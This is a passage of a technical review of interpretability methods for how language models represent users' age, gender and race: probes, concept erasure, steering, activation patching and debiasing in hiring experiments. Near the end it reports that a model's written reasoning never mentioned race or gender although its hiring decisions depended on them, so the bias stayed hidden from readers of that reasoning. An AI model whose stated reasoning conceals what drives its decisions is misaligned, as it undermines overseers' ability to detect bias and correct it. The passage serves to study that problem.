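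A probe can have high selectivity without having learned the user attribute it was trained to predict. If every older user in a dataset is courteous, a linear probe for age can easily learn courtesy instead, because courtesy is a real pattern in the data, and still fail on random labels. Its selectivity would be high even though it had learned nothing about age. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which goes too far for user attributes.

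### Stating the background facts

Even in a message that passes all these checks, the cue can change more than one belief about the user. A reader who learns that a borrower is 70 may also conclude that she is retired, owns her home and lives on a fixed income. In survey research, two versions of a question have *information equivalence* if they change only what readers believe about the attribute under study. "I am 19 years old" and "I am 70 years old" differ only in the number, but they don't have information equivalence.

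One remedy is to state the other facts in both versions:

> "I am {age} years old, I work full time and I rent my flat. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"

The model no longer has to infer whether the user works or owns a home. Tonneau and colleagues do something similar with their salary questions, which give the job, the type of company, the city, and the user's education and experience. In one, a software engineer with a computer science degree and three years of freelance work has an offer from a large technology company in Seattle. The aim is to supply every legitimate reason for a difference in pay, so that there is less justification for inferring one from the user's name.

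No list of facts about the user is complete, so the name may still suggest which university the engineer attended. People placed Black-associated names in a lower social class even when they knew the person's highest qualification. To detect remaining leakage, we can ask the model about facts that should now be equal, such as the user's income, and check whether its answers differ between ages.

Stating too many facts about the user creates a different problem. A 70-year-old who works full time and rents is less typical than a 19-year-old who does, so the model may respond to the unusual combination rather than to age. If the model's representation of older people consists largely of retirement, savings and grandchildren, holding all of these fixed leaves little of that representation to detect. Researchers have to decide which of these facts to treat as part of age, much as they do with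 race and dialect.

### Repairing the text

When a check finds leakage, the simplest repair is to rewrite the messages. If the text given to a language model for rewriting includes "I am 70 years old", the model may reintroduce the leakage by making the request more courteous. We can prevent this by removing the cue, rewriting the request once, and then putting each user's cue in front of the same rewritten request. This works only if the cue is separate from the request.

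We can't rewrite real conversations without losing what makes them real, but we can discard some. In the 100 conversations where 40 of the 50 older users and five of the 50 younger ones ask about pensions, keeping equal numbers of each age within each topic leaves ten conversations about pensions and 20 about other things. The pension detector then does no better than chance, but 70 conversations are gone. The remaining older users are also unusual, since two thirds of them don't ask about pensions, compared with a fifth of the original group.

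Another way to reduce leakage is to use several cues for each group. This leaves each cue's flaws in place and relies on those flaws differing between cues. Tonneau and colleagues recommend choosing cues that people actually use, then reporting a separate result for each cue and the range across them instead of one pooled figure. A pooled figure would hide that a probe works for labels but fails for names. They also point out that realistic cues bring in more unrelated features, so the balance table is more important when these cues are used.

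### Erasing topic or style from the activations

If the text can't be repaired, we might try to remove topic or style from the activations. An early approach used *adversarial training*, in which one network is trained to predict an attribute from a second network's activations while the second is trained to make those predictions fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to classify tweets, for example by sentiment, against an adversary trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age. When the task was sentiment and the attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy ended at chance (49.0%). But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished activations, predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

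The same thing happened in every setting they tried:

| Task | Attribute | Recovered without adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Detecting mentions of other users | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Detecting mentions of other users | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Detecting mentions of other users | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The race labels were based on location and wording, so "race" here is close to dialect. That makes the experiment a fair guide to removing style, and it suggests that a classifier used during removal can't be relied on to show that the removal worked. Elazar and Goldberg also found that rare words were more common in the tweets that new classifiers consistently got right, perhaps because the network had seen those words too few times to learn to hide them.

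*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that needs no adversary. It relies on a simple fact about linear classifiers. The average score that such a classifier gives to a group equals the score it would give to the group's average activation. If pension conversations and car loan conversations have the same average activation, every linear score has the same average for both. No linear classifier can then predict the topic with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) losses. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

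> r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and *W* rescales the activations so that their directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *P* keeps only the part along the difference between the groups, *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the result is subtracted from *h*. A common shortcut is to remove an activation's component along a single direction without rescaling. According to *MidSteer* (2026), this is a special case of LEACE if the activations already have an average of zero and their directions are uncorrelated with equal variance. Otherwise, the shortcut may change the activations more than necessary.

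The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the pension conversations lie at −2 and 2 along some direction and the car loan conversations lie at 0, the averages are equal, but a nonlinear classifier can separate the topics by their distance from 0. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, where a linear probe will perform at chance by construction. As with the adversary, the test needs a new probe, and it also needs new data.

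### When topic and user are correlated

Erasure has a more basic problem when the attribute to be removed is correlated with the one to be kept. The LEACE experiments include a likely example. Removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies reduced the gap between how often a classifier correctly recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new profession classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. This is probably because the erasure equalised the averages for women and men across all professions together, while the gap is measured within each profession.

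*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. We can see how the conflict arises in the 100 conversations about pensions and other topics. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for an older user and 0 for a younger one, and the second is 1 for pensions and 0 for anything else. We want to erase topic and keep age.

Of the 45 pension conversations, 40 come from older users, so their average is (0.89, 1). Of the 55 others, ten come from older users, so their average is (0.18, 0). The difference between the averages is (0.71, 1), and much of this supposed topic direction is age. Making the averages equal leaves only one usable number, which is age − 0.71 × topic:

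| User | Pension | Other topic |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Younger | −0.71 | 0.00 |

After the erasure, both topics average 0.18, so a linear probe cannot detect the topic across all users. But the topic still changes the number by 0.71 within each age group, so it remains readable among users of the same age. The erasure has also damaged the age information. The difference between the average older user and the average younger one has shrunk from 1 to about 0.5, because an older user who asks about a pension now looks much like a younger user who asks about something else.

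We could instead delete only the second number. That removes topic within each age group and leaves age intact, but a probe can still predict the topic from the user's age. He and colleagues give a formula for how well:

> AUROC = ½ + |β| / 2

Here β is the share of older users among the pension conversations minus their share among the rest. It equals 0.71, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A topic probe's score of 0.85 after erasure therefore isn't evidence that any topic information remains beyond what age reveals. Continuing to erase until the score fell to 0.5 would destroy the representation of age.

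He and colleagues tested their argument on image models, not language models. After LEACE, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label in all four general-purpose models they tried. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each group that shares a task label, as deleting the second number does here. In their study of chest X-rays, this version recovered most of the accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE. To use it for conversations, a researcher needs to know the user's age and the topic for each conversation, and needs enough conversations in all four cells. If the cells are equal in size, as in a crossed dataset, age does not contribute to the average difference between topics, so ordinary erasure would not do this damage.

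The erasure also needs a control, because erasing almost anything might change a model. The LEACE experiments removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models, then compared this with removing the same number of random directions. For LLaMA 7B, removing the part-of-speech information raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. If erasing a topic direction lowers an age probe's accuracy no more than erasing a random one does, there is no evidence that the probe relied on the topic direction.

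## Do directions found in controlled conversations predict and change a model's answers?

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about the user, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, *a* and *b*. Both are 1 for a 70-year-old and −1 for a 19-year-old, but the model's loan advice depends only on *b*. A probe that uses only *a* predicts the user's age correctly every time. If we raise *a* from −1 to 1 for the 19-year-old, the probe's prediction changes to 70, but the advice stays the same.

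Choi and colleagues therefore set two requirements for any method for finding a user representation. The first is *consistency*, meaning that the attribute the method reads from the activations should match the one the model's answers assume. The second is *control*, meaning that when researchers change the representation, the answers should change to fit.

### Adding a direction

*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's activations to see whether its answers change:

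> h′ = h + N × v

*v* is the direction and *N* sets the strength. With the sixty messages, we could compute *v* from the average difference between the 70-year-old's and the 19-year-old's requests about pensions, tomatoes and candle wax. We would then give the model the 19-year-old's car loan request and add *v* at some of the model's layers. If *v* represents age, the new answer should resemble the model's ordinary answer to the 70-year-old.

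The strength, *N*, affects how to interpret a changed answer. If activations along a direction of length 1 average 2.3 for older users and 0.7 for younger users, then *N* = 1.6 moves the younger users' average to the older users' average. With *N* = 16, the activation probably lies far outside the range that real messages produce, so a changed answer is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

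Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat-13B with the weights of their two kinds of probe, at layers 20 to 29. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated two answers by steering towards opposite groups, for example an adolescent and an older adult. GPT-4 then had to work out which answer belonged to which group, so guessing would succeed half the time. The success rates were:

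| Source of the direction | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control probe | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Reading probe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Across all four attributes, steering with the control probes succeeded on 117 of 120 questions, compared with 105 for the reading probes, even though the control probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steer better because they were trained on activations from the end of varied requests, where the model is preparing to answer, rather than from a sentence about the user's attribute.

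The test compares two steered answers with each other, so GPT-4 could match both correctly even if only one differed from the model's ordinary answer. It could also succeed by recognising stereotypes that the probes may have learned from the role-played conversations, such as retirement talk from older adults.

Steering also changed the factual claims in the model's answers. Before steering, its answer to a question about transport to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

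### Steering back to the stated identity

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues applied the same steering method to the clash conversations, in which users state one identity and then discuss items associated with another. They used probes trained on plain introductions. At the end of each conversation, they added the probe's weights for the stated identity, multiplied by a strength chosen for each model.

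The table shows the results for gender. "Surprisal" is the percentage of conversations in which the stated gender had the lowest surprisal, and "answers" is the percentage of answers to indirect questions that mentioned only that gender. Each cell gives the figure without steering, then with steering.

| Stated gender, items | Gemma surprisal | Gemma answers | Llama surprisal | Llama answers | OLMo surprisal | OLMo answers |
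|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 82 → 100 | 41 → 69 | 71 → 100 | 54 → 87 | 74 → 100 | 26 → 92 |
| Male, female | 51 → 100 | 46 → 81 | 31 → 100 | 63 → 66 | 86 → 100 | 32 → 83 |
| Non-binary, female | 2 → 84 | 32 → 76 | 26 → 55 | 69 → 62 | 44 → 100 | 60 → 76 |
| Non-binary, male | 0 → 98 | 27 → 73 | 31 → 53 | 69 → 62 | 34 → 100 | 61 → 72 |

Steering made the models mention the stated gender more often in ten of the twelve combinations, all except those pairing Llama with non-binary users. According to the paper's text, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in over 77% of steered conversations for every model, but its tables contain several lower figures, including the 53% and 55% above.

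Surprisal and answers don't always change together. With steering, Gemma assigned the lowest surprisal to the correct status in every conversation with users of high or low socioeconomic status, yet almost none of its answers to indirect questions mentioned that status. For Hispanic users, steering brought Llama to 99% or more on the same measure, but the share of answers that mentioned the group fell by 9 to 14 points. A direction can therefore determine how a model would complete "I think the race of this user is" without affecting its advice in the same way.

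OLMo's gender probe was unreliable by the end of a conversation, but adding its weights for "male" still raised the share of answers that mentioned men from 32% to 83%. Successful steering shows that adding a vector can change a model's answers, but the model may not rely on that vector when nobody adds it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to make the models neutral when users had stated no identity, by steering towards the probe's "no information" class. The steering mostly failed. After conversations with Hispanic-associated items, the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned the group rose from 34% to 42%. OLMo's share rose from about 33% to 44% after conversations with Black-associated items. Gemma's mentions of the associated gender did fall, by 5.5 points for women and 7.1 for men.

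The failure may have occurred because the probe learned "no information" from plain greetings. Its direction may represent a greeting without a self-description, and adding that direction might not cancel an inference from six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies.

### Predicting what the answers assume

To test consistency, Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on SynthSys to predict the model's revealed belief rather than users' real attributes. The decoder is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to take activations in place of some of its input and answer questions about them, such as which gender the model assigns to the user.

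Choi and colleagues then tested it on real conversations from PRISM with Llama 3.1 8B. To find out which gender the model assumed, they added a request to the end of two copies of each conversation. One asked for a Wikipedia biography infobox about the user, and the other asked for the user's obituary. The model answered each request ten times, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the gender in each answer. They kept a conversation if the answers to both requests pointed to the same gender, even if that gender was wrong.

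The decoder matched the users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the stated genders of PRISM users. If the 61% and 73% come from the same conversations, the model's belief must have differed from the user's stated gender in at least 12% of them. A probe that predicts stated gender more accurately could therefore be worse at predicting what the model will do.

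The 73% accuracy is less impressive if the revealed beliefs are unevenly split. If the model treated the user as male in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always answered "male" would do nearly as well.

The follow-up question can also bias the belief it is meant to reveal. Choi and colleagues rejected requests for a story about the user for this reason, and they found no suitable requests for other attributes or for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The infobox and obituary requests could also be biased, since most Wikipedia biographies are about men. If both requests bias the answers towards men, the answers will agree and pass the filter. Making the same requests after a conversation with no cues to gender would measure that bias.

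With the 70B model, the decoder could be checked only against users' stated gender. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for asking directly with a free answer and 6% for asking with multiple choice. Always guessing the more common gender would probably do at least as well as the decoder.

### Decoders that read but don't steer

Choi and colleagues tested whether they could control a model's answers to short self-descriptions, such as a message from someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew. They adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder would give a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then put the adjusted activations back into the model and checked whether its answers had changed too.

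They compared a decoder that reads every layer with one that reads only layer 15, and neither was clearly better at reading user attributes. Adjustments made with the all-layer decoder usually moved the model's answers to the new value. Adjustments made with the single-layer decoder changed that decoder's reading in much the same way, but the model's answers changed far less because, as with *a* and *b*, the adjustments didn't change enough of what the model uses.

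Training data had a similar effect. A decoder trained on an older, more general dataset read the self-descriptions almost perfectly but was worse than the decoder trained on SynthSys at changing the model's answers.

Choi and colleagues also changed the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons most influenced the model when it named the user's country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Activating the France neurons while the model processed the user's message made it more likely to name France in the infobox. Both decoders' readings followed this change fairly closely, although neither had been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the decoders detect something the model uses. But because the neurons were chosen for their influence on naming the country, they may partly represent France as a subject rather than as the user's home.

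### Copying activations between matched conversations

*Patching* copies activations from one conversation into another. With the two car loan messages, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the 70-year-old's message and save the activations.
2. Run it on the 19-year-old's message, but at one layer replace the activation at a chosen token, such as the final question mark, with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers finish, and see how far the answer has moved towards the one for the 70-year-old.

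If *m* measures some feature of the answer, the share of the age effect that the patch transfers is

> share = (m_patched − m_19) / (m_70 − m_19)

Suppose the model advises the 19-year-old to repay the loan over five years and the 70-year-old to repay it over three. If the patch changes the recommendation to four years, the share is 0.5.

Matched pairs suit patching because every token in the request has a counterpart, and only the effects of the age differ. If we copied the activation from a 70-year-old's question about pensions, we would transfer the topic as well. We can also compare the patched answer with the model's answer to the other message, which a completely successful patch would reproduce.

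Copying the activations of every token at a layer would reproduce the answer given to the 70-year-old, so the useful experiments copy only a few. Later layers can then still use the 19-year-old's stated age, which remains in the text, so a weak effect doesn't prove that the copied activations lack information about age. A strong effect could come from a trace of the numeral 70 rather than a representation of an older person. Repeating the experiment with activations from a conversation that includes "I live at number 70" would test for this.

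### Swapping an applicant's race

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used patching to study how Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B represent the race of job and university applicants. The study is a detailed test of whether a representation found in controlled texts works elsewhere, but it is not evidence about users, because the applicants are people described in the prompt. Each university application gave a grade average, the number of clubs and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested a race. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White-associated names and 50% of those with Black-associated names.

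Copying a whole activation between two applicants would transfer their grades as well. Nguyen and Tan therefore looked for a *subspace*, a set of directions, that contains the applicant's race and little else. For Gemma they used 500 dimensions of the 2,048 in each activation. A patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies inside the subspace:

> h′ = (part of the first applicant's activation outside the subspace) + (part of the second applicant's activation inside it)

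A patched decision is correct if it matches the model's decision when the first applicant's qualifications appear with the second applicant's name. That prompt and the first applicant's original prompt form a matched pair. Nguyen and Tan adjusted the subspace to make the patched decisions correct as often as possible, then tested it on new applicants.

For Gemma, the decisions agreed 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring, at the last token of the prompt and the best layer. At many other places, agreement was no better than chance. Llama's best result was 72%. So part of the activation carries the name's effect on the decision, but that effect may include more than race. Changing Connor to Lakesha also changes the applicant's gender and perhaps their apparent social class, and the training rewards a subspace that transfers all of this.

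Nguyen and Tan then replaced the contents of the subspace with their average over applicants of all races. They measured bias by comparing the model's decisions for applicants of four races with identical qualifications. A score of 0 means race never changes the decision, and 50 means the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. The replacement lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 for admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 for hiring.

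To see whether the subspace generalises, they learned it from free-text admissions prompts and applied it in three new settings. The table gives Gemma's bias scores:

| New setting | No change | Race subspace averaged | Random subspace removed | Whole activation averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| Admissions, bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| Admissions, race stated instead of a name | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | 5.1 |

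The comparisons undermine most of the three apparent successes in the third column. In hiring, removing 500 random dimensions achieved over 70% of the same reduction. With the bulleted list, the score fell because Gemma rejected nearly everyone; its acceptance rate dropped from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation worked almost as well as averaging the race subspace. Only the transfer to hiring is reasonable, though modest, evidence of a shared race representation.

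Gemma favoured White applicants when names signalled race, but when race was stated directly, it admitted only 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black applicants. A subspace learned from names would therefore have to work for a cue that has nearly the opposite effect on the decision.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with transfer in four larger models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two versions of Gemma 3). Given a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models recommended applicants of different races for interview at almost equal rates. Adding details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its company culture, brought out a bias in favour of Black and female applicants. The gap between races in Mistral's recommendation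 rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic decision prompts that differed in the person's name. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result to get a direction *u* of length 1. They then changed every activation to

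> h′ = h − (h · u − m) × u

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. If Black applicants average 3 along the race direction and White applicants average 1, this formula sets everyone to 2. Setting everyone to 0 instead would put them outside the range of both groups, and doing so severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The edit reduced the gaps on real résumés to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but listed an alumni group. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The directions came from names in synthetic prompts, so they had transferred to a different kind of cue and text. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also suggest class or prestige, but they consider the success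 of a race direction the strongest evidence that race was involved.

The edit did little damage to the models' general abilities. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

Several differences could explain why these directions transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, subtracted averages instead of training a subspace to change decisions, and edited every token at every layer instead of only the last token at one layer. The larger edit leaves fewer places where the model could recover the applicant's race. But it also changes more of the model, so it would be important to compare it with the same edit using a random direction.

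Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

### Testing at several turns

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* studies directions that separate true answers from false ones and ethical answers from unethical ones, and shows that some of them reverse as a conversation continues. It does not study directions for user attributes.

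The researchers trained a linear classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations for correct and incorrect yes-or-no answers. They then measured how well it separated the two after each turn of a conversation:

> margin = sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

The margin is positive when the direction works and negative when it has reversed. After conversations in which the model played a conscious being or a spiritual guide, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal also occurred when the researchers replayed a conversation written by another model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version. Tests on small models may therefore make directions look more stable than they are in large ones.

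Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The steering tests used different token positions from the classifier, so they don't show that the same change caused both results.

The equivalent test for a user's age would apply the same direction after one, three and six turns, and check both its readings and its effect on the answers. At each point, we would ask one question about the conversation's topic and one about something unrelated. In some conversations, the user should speak for someone else, such as a 70-year-old who asks for help with a letter in her 19-year-old grandson's name. A direction for the user's age should still indicate an older adult, but a direction for the voice in the text might switch to indicating a young one. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured their probes at several turns, but the steering results above come only from the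 end of the conversation.

### The user or the vocabulary?

Steering towards "older adult" might make a model treat its user as older, or it might just make words like "retirement" and "grandchildren" more likely in anything the model writes. In both cases, GPT-4 would recognise the answer as the one meant for an older adult.

One of Neplenbroek and colleagues' examples suggests that vocabulary plays some part in the effect of steering. They steered Gemma towards "male" while it wrote a story about the user's hobby. At a strength of 200, which they chose for their experiments, it wrote a normal story about a man. At 500, the man sat in his "working son", and with a stronger push, Gemma endlessly repeated phrases about a son. The word that took over was male, as we would expect if the direction promotes male vocabulary. But pushing any model this far will probably ruin its text, so the example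 doesn't show what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

The best control is to ask about someone else. Suppose we steer the model towards an older user and give it two requests:

> "What should I do this weekend?"
>
> "My neighbour is 19. What should she do this weekend?"

A direction that represents the user's age should change the first answer much more than the second. A vocabulary direction should bring garden centres and grandchildren into both. We can measure the difference as

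> specificity = (change in answers about the user) − (change in answers about the neighbour)

It won't exactly equal the first term even for a perfect user representation, because a model might reasonably suggest different things for a neighbour depending on who is asking. We can limit this by asking for facts about the neighbour instead of recommendations.

We can also choose questions whose answers depend on age but don't involve the usual vocabulary of old age. Suppose a user who hasn't given her age asks for a sample form with her details filled in. In 2026, steering the model towards treating her as a 70-year-old should make it fill in a year of birth around 1956. We wouldn't expect a direction that only promotes talk of retirement to do that.

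We can also use the mirror design to find a direction for the topic with age held fixed, by subtracting the activations for a 19-year-old's car loan question from those for the same user's pension question. If adding this direction changes the answers in the same way as adding an age direction of the same length, the age direction may represent little besides the topic of pensions. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much the answers change under any disturbance of that size.

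Where we add the vector matters too. Chen and colleagues kept adding it until the response was complete, so it could directly promote stereotyped words at each step. Choi and colleagues changed the neurons they studied only while the model processed the user's message. Their change could affect the answer only through what the model carried forward from the message, so it was less likely to promote particular words directly. But the model could still have carried forward a subject, such as France, instead of a fact about the user.

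This objection applies less to the hiring experiments. Karvonen and Marks asked for yes or no, so stereotyped words in the answer can't explain their results. They also removed a difference between groups instead of adding one. If removing the race direction closes a gap in interview rates and removing a random direction does not, the model must have been using something along the race direction. The same experiment with users would find an age direction from conversations that state the user's age, set the value along it to the midpoint in conversations where only earlier messages hint at age, and check whether the difference in advice disappears.
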